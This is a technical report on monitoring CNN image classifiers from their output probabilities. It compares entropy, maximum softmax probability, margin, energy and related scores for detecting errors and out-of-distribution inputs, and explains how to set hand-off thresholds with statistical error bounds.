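# Monitoring the reliability of convolutional neural networks from their output entropy: methods, tests and limits

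## What a monitor can see and what it is asked to detect

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labeled examples to recognize patterns in images. As a classifier, it takes an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes, usually with a probability for each. Developers test it on held-out images with known answers, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, point out that this average does not show which individual predictions to trust. The operators of a radiology triage tool or an inspection camera need to know this for every image, because they must either act on the output or pass the case to a person.

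A reliability monitor is a second, usually much simpler program that runs alongside the classifier. For each prediction, it computes a single score that should reflect how likely the prediction is to be wrong. One common score is the entropy of the class probabilities. It requires no change to the network, and a customer who rents the classifier over the internet can often compute it. How useful the score is depends on what the classifier returns and which kind of failure the customer wants to catch.

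### From pixels to entropy

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across it, multiplying the weights by the values underneath at each position and adding up the products. Each grid of weights produces a map of where a small pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers repeat the operation on these maps to detect larger and more complicated patterns. The network then condenses the maps into one list of numbers, the feature vector. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses ResNet-18, a CNN with 18 layers, as a baseline. The network's feature vector has 512 entries, which a final layer converts into ten numbers, one for each class.

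Those ten numbers are the logits, the network's raw class scores. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities p by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. For example, if four classes have logits 4.57, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Adding ten to all four logits multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

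Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.17 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. The leading class contributes 0.03 and each of the others 0.046. If all four classes have probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four classes. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 6.91 nats, so an entropy value means little unless the number of classes is known.

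Entropy monitoring assumes that wrong predictions tend to have flatter probabilities, and so higher entropy, than correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two CNNs. In a network based on the VGG16 design, entropy was low for correct predictions and high for errors, with a clear separation. In GoogLeNet, the gap was smaller and entropy was higher even for correct predictions. An entropy score that works well on one network may therefore work less well on another.

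### Levels of access

The scores a monitor can compute depend on the information it receives. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which deals with models behind commercial interfaces, distinguishes between access to logits, to the full set of probabilities and to the label alone. It explains that providers often withhold logits because outsiders can use them to train a copy of the model. They return probabilities because customers want to set thresholds on them. The table adds intermediate and deeper levels of access. At each level, a monitor can also compute the scores in the rows above.

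| Access | What the monitor receives | Scores this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted class | None from a single query; with repeated queries, whether the label survives changes to the image |
| Top few probabilities | The most probable classes and their probabilities | Maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class; margin; upper and lower limits on entropy |
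| All probabilities | The whole softmax output | Exact entropy |
| Logits | Raw class scores | Largest logit; energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits |
| Activations, read only | Values inside the network | Distance between an image's features and those of the training images |
| Full access | Weights and gradients, with permission to alter the network | Scores that use gradients, or that switch off parts of the network at random and compare the results |

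*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) tabulates nine measures, and entropy is one of two that use only the classifier's output and need no preparation beforehand.

A monitor can compute some logit-based quantities from the softmax probabilities alone. The margin, which is the difference between the two largest logits, equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. In the example, ln(0.97/0.01) is 4.57. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax, but raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives identical numbers. *Adapting in the Dark* and *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless class it among the methods that require logits. In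 practice, rounding can prevent both calculations, since nobody can recover a ratio from 1.00 and 0.00. The energy score cannot be computed from probabilities because it depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

Real services do not always fit these levels neatly. *package params*, a programming reference for Google's image-classification settings, describes an interface that returns at most ten predictions by default. If a classifier has 100 classes and the monitor receives only the top two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 could all belong to one class or be spread evenly over the other 98. The entropy is then between 0.80 and 1.26 nats. The monitor can distinguish this prediction from a confident one with an entropy of 0.17 nats, but cannot rank it precisely among predictions with similar entropy.

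Some confidence values do not form a softmax distribution. A sample output in Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.5, which add up to more than one. In an example from AWS's *detect labels*, flower, plant and tulip each get 99.06 percent. These labels are not mutually exclusive, so the entropy formula does not apply to them directly. A sensible first step is to check whether the full set of returned numbers sums to one.

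The word "non-invasive" has two meanings in this field. Some authors use it to mean only that monitoring leaves the network unaltered. *Entropy-Based Non-Invasive Reliability Monitoring of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nazeri and Hafez, 2025) uses it this way for an activation monitor, which reads the entropy of the values inside a VGG-16 network and therefore requires access to them. In the stricter meaning, which this report uses from here on, a non-invasive monitor receives the classifier's output, and possibly the image, but no weights or activations. This report calls it an output-only monitor and discusses activation monitors only for comparison.

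A monitor that may use the network's gradients is also no longer output-only. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a "Totally Black Box" setting, where only the probabilities are available, from a "Partially Black Box" setting, where the monitor may also use gradients to adjust the image.

### Three jobs under one name

A monitor's operator may want to detect a single wrong prediction, an image from an unfamiliar source, or a change in a whole stream of images. A monitor that detects one of these well can be poor at detecting another.

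Error detection, also called misclassification detection or failure prediction, means ranking a classifier's wrong predictions as more suspect than its right ones. A monitor can make two mistakes: rejecting a correct prediction or accepting an incorrect one. Granese and colleagues prove that the best possible rule rejects an image when its true probability of error exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows that probability, so an output-only monitor uses the classifier's own probabilities instead. Choosing the threshold means trading coverage, the share of predictions the monitor accepts, against selective risk, the error rate among them.

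Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs from a source or class absent from the training data. Entropy can help identify them because OOD inputs often produce flatter probabilities, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) notes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) counts entropy among the simplest OOD scores. OOD detection differs from error detection because a network can misclassify familiar images and correctly classify some unfamiliar ones.

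*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether an image resembles the training data is only loosely connected to whether the network classifies it correctly. The researchers tested a ResNet-34 network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 37.9 percent at the strongest setting, where the images were plainly unlike the training data. Yet the network still recognized one heavily brightened cat, while it labeled an unaltered frog from the same test set a ship. It also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

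Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of the classifier's errors, because some occur on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from, and counted how many errors it caught. Across 18 experiments with new classes, the median share caught was below 93 percent. The results were worse for altered images and deliberate attacks. The exact share depends on how many familiar images a test includes.

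People can also disagree about what counts as OOD. At the second brightness level, for example, the network was still right on 80 percent of the images, and it is debatable whether those images are OOD. Whether a prediction is wrong is much clearer, at least when the label is available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection during landing, separates error detection from OOD detection for similar reasons. It also adds a check on operating conditions that engineers specify in advance, such as position or weather. This check does not have to use the network's output.

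*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stream monitoring, which examines batches of inputs, from OOD detection, which examines individual inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a monitor that compares the outputs in a recent window with those from an earlier period and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. It suggests softmax entropy as one of the quantities to track. If a camera lens slowly fogs over and average entropy rises gradually from 0.30 to 0.45 nats, each image can still look normal, but the change may be unmistakable over 10,000 images. A single bizarre image among those 10,000 would hardly change the average.

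An alarm about a stream does not establish that accuracy has dropped. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, Leest and colleagues report that some shifts are harmless and some failures never appear as a detectable shift.

### Measuring how well a score separates cases

Researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for both error detection and OOD detection. It is the chance that a random positive case, such as an error, gets a more suspicious score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two errors have entropies of 1.10 and 0.40, and three correct predictions have entropies of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.60, the error has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

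With this measure one can ask what each level of access is worth. Lee and colleagues did so for images of classes that the classifier had no label for, averaging over five benchmarks:

- Random scores reached 0.498, as they should.
- With only the predicted label, their own method reached 0.632. It blends the image with others and observes how the label changes.
- MSP reached 0.875 and entropy 0.891, each from a single query.
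- With logits, the energy score reached 0.872 and the largest logit 0.888.
- Their best method with access to activations reached 0.900.

Nearly all of the improvement came from using the probabilities instead of the label. Deeper access added about one point over plain entropy. This is encouraging for output-only monitors, but the classifier was CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer that matches images to class names, rather than a CNN. The experiment also concerned new classes, not ordinary errors.

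### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a network receives in use and the data it was trained on. Let X be the image and Y its correct label. Shifts differ in which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has changed.

When image quality changes, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the right answer for a given image, stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. Dario and colleagues mention weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as causes, and the brightened cat is an example.

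In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X | Y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a disease classifier trained when the disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. Each image looks much like the training images of its class, so a monitor that examines images one at a time will find little evidence of the shift. The shift is easier to detect from the mix of predictions over a week.

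New classes are a more severe problem because the classifier has no correct answer for them. For example, any prediction that a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes makes on a picture of a dinosaur is an error, as Guérin and colleagues point out. Dario and colleagues count new classes as semantic shift, which also covers other changes to what a scene contains.

The meaning of the labels may also change. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when new clinical guidelines assign a different diagnosis to the same patient features. If the images stay the same, a fixed network returns the same outputs, so no score that uses only outputs can detect the change, and fresh labels are needed.

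### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Among predictions with a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. Calibration can fail when a model is used in a new setting. Guan and colleagues describe a model from a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20 percent do. They also cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which the models still ranked patients about as well as before but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. These were clinical risk models, but the distinction between ranking and calibration also applies to image classifiers.

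A classifier's scores can rank its predictions well even when they are poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Imagine a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time when its score is 0.99 and 60 percent of the time when its score is 0.90. It is badly overconfident, but its lower-scoring predictions are wrong more often, so a monitor could still use the scores to flag riskier predictions. The operator cannot, however, read 0.99 as a one percent chance of error. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of warnings on this subject, including that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence."

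### Why labels are usually missing

An operator who had correct labels for the images in use could count errors and raise an alarm when accuracy fell too far below its original level. Leest and colleagues explain that many systems instead get only delayed or partial feedback. A biopsy that settles whether a scan showed a tumor may come weeks after the prediction. If doctors follow up only the scans that the classifier marks as suspicious, nobody may ever learn which of the others it got wrong. Paying experts to label everything would defeat much of the purpose of having a classifier.

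Labels from before deployment are of limited help in detecting errors. Granese and colleagues observe that a good classifier makes too few mistakes to train a good detector on, so they compute their score directly from the probabilities, without training on errors.

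## Choosing a score to compute from the output

A monitor can compute several scores from the same probabilities, each with only a few arithmetic operations per class and no second query. When Lee and colleagues tried to detect images of new classes, MSP, entropy and two scores computed from logits performed within two points of each other. The differences are larger for ordinary errors and depend partly on the network's training.

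### The probability of the predicted class

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

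The probabilities were misleading when taken at face value. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 80 percent, and the digit classifier's average MSP on random noise was 91 percent. MSP was still useful for detecting errors because correct predictions tended to have even higher values.

Theory also supports MSP. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, one minus MSP would be the true chance of error, and a threshold on it would be the best possible rule. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that this is Chow's rule, from 1970. A score that ranks predictions differently can therefore beat MSP at error detection only by making up for mistakes in the probabilities.

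### Seven scores and where they disagree

The table gives the formulas, where p_(1) is the largest probability, p_(2) the second largest, and so on. It also shows their values for two predictions from an imaginary five-class network. Prediction A has probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and prediction B has (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

| Score | Formula | Suspect when | A | B | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
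| MSP | p_(1) | Low | 0.50 | 0.60 | Top probability |
| Margin | ln p_(1) − ln p_(2) | Low | 0 | 1.79 | Top two probabilities |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i ln p_i | High | 0.69 | 1.23 | All probabilities |
| Sum of squares (DOCTOR) | 1 − Σ p_i² | High | 0.50 | 0.60 | All probabilities |
| Generalized entropy (GEN), exponent γ = 0.1 | Σ p_(i)^γ (1 − p_(i))^γ over the M largest | High | 1.74 | 4.01 | Top M probabilities |
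| Largest logit | max z_i | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Logits |
| Energy | ln Σ exp(z_i) | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Logits |

MSP and the margin rank A as more suspect. Entropy, the sum of squares and GEN rank B as more suspect because it has four plausible alternatives to the top class, whereas A has only one. If the probabilities are right, A is wrong 50 percent of the time and B 40 percent, so an error detector should flag A first. The number of alternatives doesn't affect the chance that the top class is right, but it may help show whether the image belongs to any of the classes.

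These disagreements disappear when there are only two classes. The second probability is one minus the first, so all five probability-based scores depend only on MSP, and each consistently rises or consistently falls as MSP goes from 0.5 to 1. For an inspection camera that sorts parts into "defective" and "sound", any of the five scores will give the same ranking of images.

**The sum of squares.** The score 1 − Σ p_i² is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the classifier's output probabilities differ. Granese and colleagues prove that the true probability of error lies between 1 − √(Σ p_i²) and 1 − Σ p_i², give or take a term that grows with the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. For prediction B, these limits are 0.37 and 0.60.

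DOCTOR has two versions. One rejects an image when (1 − Σ p_i²) / Σ p_i² exceeds a threshold, and the other when (1 − MSP) / MSP does. Cattelan and Silva show that the second version is equivalent to MSP with a differently expressed threshold, so it should have the same AUROC as MSP. However, Granese and colleagues report AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.685 for the second version and 0.938 for MSP. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the difference comes from numerical imprecision caused by testing too few thresholds.

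Similar caution applies to the reported advantage of the sum of squares over MSP, which was 0.002 on CIFAR-10, 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and zero on two other image collections. The same table shows a difference of 0.007 on a set of film reviews with two classes, even though both scores must rank the inputs in the same order when there are only two classes.

When a service returns only a few probabilities, the missing ones affect the sum of squares less than the entropy. In the earlier example of a 100-class network that returned only 0.7 and 0.2, the entropy was uncertain by almost half a nat. The squares of the missing probabilities add at most 0.01, so Σ p_i² must lie between 0.53 and 0.54.

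Several of these scores are versions of Rényi entropy, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes as a generalization of Shannon entropy that emphasizes different parts of the distribution. Rényi entropy of order α is ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α), and a higher α gives less weight to small probabilities. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it is −ln Σ p_i², which ranks predictions exactly as the sum of squares does. As α goes to infinity, it approaches −ln MSP.

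**Generalized entropy (GEN)**, by contrast, gives small probabilities much more weight. Liu, Lochman and Zach designed it in *GEN* (2023) for OOD detection from softmax probabilities alone. They reasoned that training pushes a network to put all its probability on one class, so even a slight departure from this may indicate an unfamiliar image.

This sensitivity is a problem when there are many classes. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to the score. In a 1,000-class network, 900 such classes would add about 226, while two leading classes with probabilities near 0.5 would add only 1.74. The same 900 classes would add just 0.01 nats to ordinary entropy. Liu and colleagues therefore sum over only the M most probable classes, and they found M = 100 enough for 1,000 classes. GEN can also be used with a service that returns a short list, provided M is no larger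 than the number of classes listed and the service does not round small probabilities to zero.

### What the logits add

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class is subtracted from another:

ln p_i − ln p_j = z_i − z_j

The probabilities therefore determine every difference between logits, but not the common term, which is the energy score. Applying the energy formula to the log-probabilities doesn't recover it, because the result, ln Σ p_i, is zero for every image. The largest logit can't be recovered either, because the largest log-probability is ln MSP.

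*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues that this missing level helps to spot unfamiliar images, because familiar images tend to produce larger logits overall. In its example, a familiar image and a picture of a house number had nearly identical MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

It is less clear whether the overall level of the logits helps detect ordinary errors. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Adding ten to all the logits of an image raises the energy score by ten but leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss itself does not link the overall level to the chance of being right.

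### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which flattens the probabilities if T is above 1 and sharpens them if T is below 1. Developers usually choose T to maximize the probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels of held-out images, which tends to improve calibration. The logits of each image stay in the same order, so the predicted classes do not change.

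The order of the images can change, however. If d_j is the distance between the largest logit and that of another class j, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

where the sum covers every class except the predicted one. With two classes the sum has a single term, and changing T moves all the MSPs without reordering them. With three or more classes, T also determines how much distant rivals count relative to close ones.

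For example, take one image with logits (1.8, 0, 0) and another with (1, 0, −∞), where the last class has zero probability. At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.75 and 0.73, so the first prediction looks more reliable. At T = 2 they are 0.55 and 0.62, so the second does. The first image has two competing classes with logits fairly far below the top one, and the higher temperature gives them more weight.

At a very low temperature, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends almost entirely on the margin between the two largest logits, so MSP and the margin rank images almost identically. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which MSP ranks three images in three different orders at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3. Changing the temperature T never changes the rankings by margin or by largest logit, because these scores are divided by the same T for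 every image.

### Which score finds the most errors

Kalita and Singh compared the scores on four CNN designs and four image collections: CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (everyday objects and animals), Intel-Scene (landscapes and buildings), and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). They froze networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained only a new final layer for each of the four collections. They ran each of the 16 configurations three times, for 48 runs in total. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

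| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Largest logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

MSP and the margin are practically tied, and entropy is slightly behind. Entropy leads only on OCTMNIST, by 0.004 over MSP, which could be chance. The classifiers were right on only about 63 percent of those scans, and the test set had a different mix of classes from the training set, so the probabilities were less trustworthy and the argument for MSP is weaker there.

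Other networks show equally small gaps. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.923 for both MSP and entropy on a single ResNet-18. Kalita and Singh tested 14 fully trained CNNs on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found an AUROC of 0.837 for entropy, 0.836 for DOCTOR and 0.835 for MSP.

The largest logit and energy do much worse, especially on Intel-Scene. Kalita and Singh attribute energy's weakness to their training method, because the new final layers leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. That may account for part of the gap, but energy also did worse than MSP, by 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and 0.082 on CIFAR-100, when Granese and colleagues tested networks without such layers.

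MSP is not always the best score, though. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and could improve on MSP noticeably for 58 of them. For each score, they accepted predictions in order from least to most suspect and averaged the error rate of the accepted predictions over all levels of coverage. They rescaled the result so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 a random one. The table shows two CNNs. Cattelan and Silva chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because its MSP was unusually bad at finding errors, and VGG16 as a less accurate network whose MSP already worked well.

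| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Sum of squares | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| MSP, temperature tuned to rank errors | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Entropy, temperature tuned to rank errors | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| Normalized largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, plain entropy is considerably worse than MSP, and the margin is far better than both. Cattelan and Silva found evidence that the problem is underconfidence, rather than the overconfidence they had expected. Some networks give too much probability to the least likely classes, which adds noise to MSP and even more to entropy, while the margin uses only the top two classes. The researchers suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability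 on every wrong class.

Without tuning, neither entropy nor the sum of squares beat MSP by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 classifiers. This is fairly strong evidence against choosing raw entropy over MSP when the only aim is to find errors on familiar kinds of images.

Tuning the temperature removed most of the problem, but T has to be chosen to improve the ranking of errors. Choosing it for calibration, as is usual, only reduced the MSP figure for EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.440 to 0.351. Changing the temperature swaps two images in the ranking if their scores cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, and many pairs may do so. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues instead that temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose scores tie at the chosen temperature, but the improvement on EfficientNet-V2-XL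 can only have come from reordering. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, by contrast, temperature scaling changed the AUROC by at most 0.001 on any collection.

The last row of the table is a score that Cattelan and Silva designed themselves. It subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of their overall size:

(max z_i − z̄) / (Σ_j |z_j − z̄|^k)^(1/k)

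The operator tunes the score's exponent, k. A monitor can compute the score from log-probabilities because subtracting their average cancels the unknown common term, but it needs all of them, with none rounded to zero. For ImageNet, fewer than 500 labeled images were enough to tune k nearly optimally. The score made VGG16 slightly worse, so the researchers recommend going back to MSP whenever the labeled images show no improvement.

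An operator with a labeled reference sample can run the same comparison. Without labels, MSP is the safer default if the operator doesn't know how the network was trained. The margin is a reasonable alternative if the developers used label smoothing.

### Why a good OOD score can miss errors

Error detection and OOD detection sometimes require opposite rankings of the same inputs. For example, a four-class network whose first two classes are similar dog breeds might produce logits of (12, 12, 0, 0) for a clear photograph of a dog, because it detects a dog but does not distinguish the breeds. It might produce (5, 0, 0, 0) for a photograph of an object from none of the four classes.

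| Image | MSP | Entropy | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of uncertain breed | 0.50 | 0.69 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Unknown object | 0.98 | 0.12 | 5 | 5.0 |

An error detector should flag the dog, as MSP and entropy do, because the network has an even chance of naming the wrong breed. An OOD detector should flag the unknown object, as the largest logit and the energy score do. A high logit for a second class lowers MSP because it makes a mistake more likely, but raises the energy score because it is further evidence that the network has recognized something.

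This problem grows with the number of similar classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the largest logit as a baseline for large collections, on the grounds that the number of classes does not affect unnormalized logits. Real networks don't always follow the pattern in the example, however. Liu and colleagues tested several scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet, using four collections of unfamiliar images. These are the average AUROCs for the three purely convolutional designs:

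| Network | MSP | Entropy | GEN | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (a ResNet with 101 layers) | 0.770 | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| RepVGG | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50-D | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.828 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

Entropy does better than MSP on all three, the reverse of their usual order for detecting errors, and GEN does better than entropy. How widely the network spreads the remaining probability evidently helps somewhat in identifying unfamiliar images. Energy was designed for this task but does worse than entropy on every network in the table. On a vision transformer (ViT), however, energy reached 0.949, compared with 0.943 for GEN and 0.893 for MSP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) likewise found that the best of MSP, the largest logit and energy varied between networks.

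Entropy's advantage over MSP is small and does not always appear. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.862 for entropy and 0.861 for MSP on images from CIFAR-100, and 0.884 and 0.882 on images of house numbers. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant advantage on the usual overconfident networks. Entropy helped much more when the researchers trained networks to produce flatter probabilities, but someone who only rents a classifier cannot change its training.

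*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found the opposite order on one test. It set each threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. With a ResNet-50, 77 percent passed under MSP and 82 percent under entropy. The figures were 78 percent for energy and 80 percent for the largest logit, so none of the four scores would have given much protection.

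To catch both kinds of failure, an operator can compute two scores from the same query, such as MSP for errors and GEN for unfamiliar images, and give each its own threshold. A labeled reference sample from normal operation can be used to check the error score, but not the score for unfamiliar images, because it contains few or no such images.

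## Setting the threshold for handing a prediction to a person

A score ranks predictions by how suspect they are, but the operator still has to choose a threshold. The system accepts predictions on one side of it and sends the rest to a person or some other fallback. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes a larger system built around such a monitor, which ignores the network's prediction when uncertainty is too high and does something safe instead. A self-driving car might stop at the side of the street, and a photo service might ask a person to label the image.

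Weiss and Tonella set the threshold by its false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects. They did not rely on errors in held-out data because, they reasoned, those may not resemble the errors a system makes in use. On handwritten digits, an entropy threshold set for 10 percent false alarms raised accuracy from 96 percent to nearly 100 percent, while the monitor still accepted 87 percent of the images.

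This method limits how many correct predictions the monitor hands to a person, but not how many errors it accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a way to limit the errors. The operator sets a tolerable error rate, and the monitor accepts as many predictions as it can within that limit. Much of the later work on thresholds follows this approach.

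### Coverage and selective risk

An entropy monitor accepts a prediction whose entropy is at or below the threshold. If it accepts m of N labeled predictions and k of those m are wrong, coverage is m/N and selective risk is k/m. If it accepts none, selective risk is undefined rather than zero.

Gogulapati measured both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 92.92 percent of 10,000 test images. Entropy and MSP ranked this network's errors equally well. The table shows the results as the monitor accepts more predictions, starting with those of lowest entropy.

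| Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |

Sending the most suspect tenth of the images to a person would remove 427 of the 708 errors. Lowering coverage from 90 to 80 percent would take the same amount of extra work and remove 183 more. The best threshold depends on the costs of an error and of a person's time. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that these costs are often hard to state, so they ask for a target error rate instead. The target should be below the classifier's ordinary error rate. A 10 percent target would achieve little for this network, since accepting every prediction already meets it.

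### From a count of errors to a bound

A threshold chosen directly from a table like this one can be unreliable if the operator has only a few hundred labeled images, because the error rate on a small sample depends partly on chance. If the true selective risk is 2 percent, a sample of 100 accepted images will contain no errors about 13 percent of the time.

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold by an upper bound on the error rate:

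1. Freeze the classifier and the score.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels in the reference sample.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted reference images, m, and the errors among them, k.
4. Use m and k to compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
5. Among the candidates whose bound is within the target, choose the one that accepts the most images. If there is none, the monitor has no certified threshold, and a person has to check everything.

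Step 4 commonly uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Suppose the true selective risk is b, and the accepted images are independent draws from one source. The probability of seeing k or fewer errors among m images is then

P = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m images are wrong. P falls as b rises, because a high error rate makes a low count less likely. The operator picks a small failure probability d, such as 0.05, and takes as the bound the value of b at which P equals d. Any higher error rate would have produced so few errors with a probability below d.

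If there are no errors, only the term for j = 0 remains:

(1 − b)^m = d, so b = 1 − d^(1/m)

If 100 accepted images contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at d = 0.05 is 3.0 percent. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 percent takes at least 59 accepted images without an error, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just below 0.05.

A failure probability of 5 percent means that if the operator collected many reference samples of the same kind, the bound would fall below the true selective risk for at most 5 percent of them. The operator has only one sample and cannot tell whether it is one of these. The bound also describes a long-run rate, so a particular day's predictions can still contain more errors than the target allows.

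### Paying for the search

The calculation holds for one threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best has 20 chances to pick one that looks good only by chance. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) notes that searching L thresholds can raise the failure probability from d to as much as L times d. This worst case is pessimistic because neighboring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so chance tends to affect them in the same way. The uncorrected search still did not reliably meet its guarantee in the study's experiments.

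The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which allows the bound for each of the L rules a failure probability of d/L. The probability that at least one bound fails is then at most their sum, d. This is true even when the rules share images, so the operator may compare all the bounds and pick any rule whose bound meets the target.

Gogulapati compared 315 rules, combining five scores, 21 candidate thresholds per score and three reference sample sizes. Each rule's allowed failure probability was therefore 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. At that level, certifying a 5 percent error rate takes at least 171 accepted images without an error. A single error raises the minimum to 220. An operator who chose one score and one sample size in advance would have to correct for only 21 rules and would need 118 accepted images without an error.

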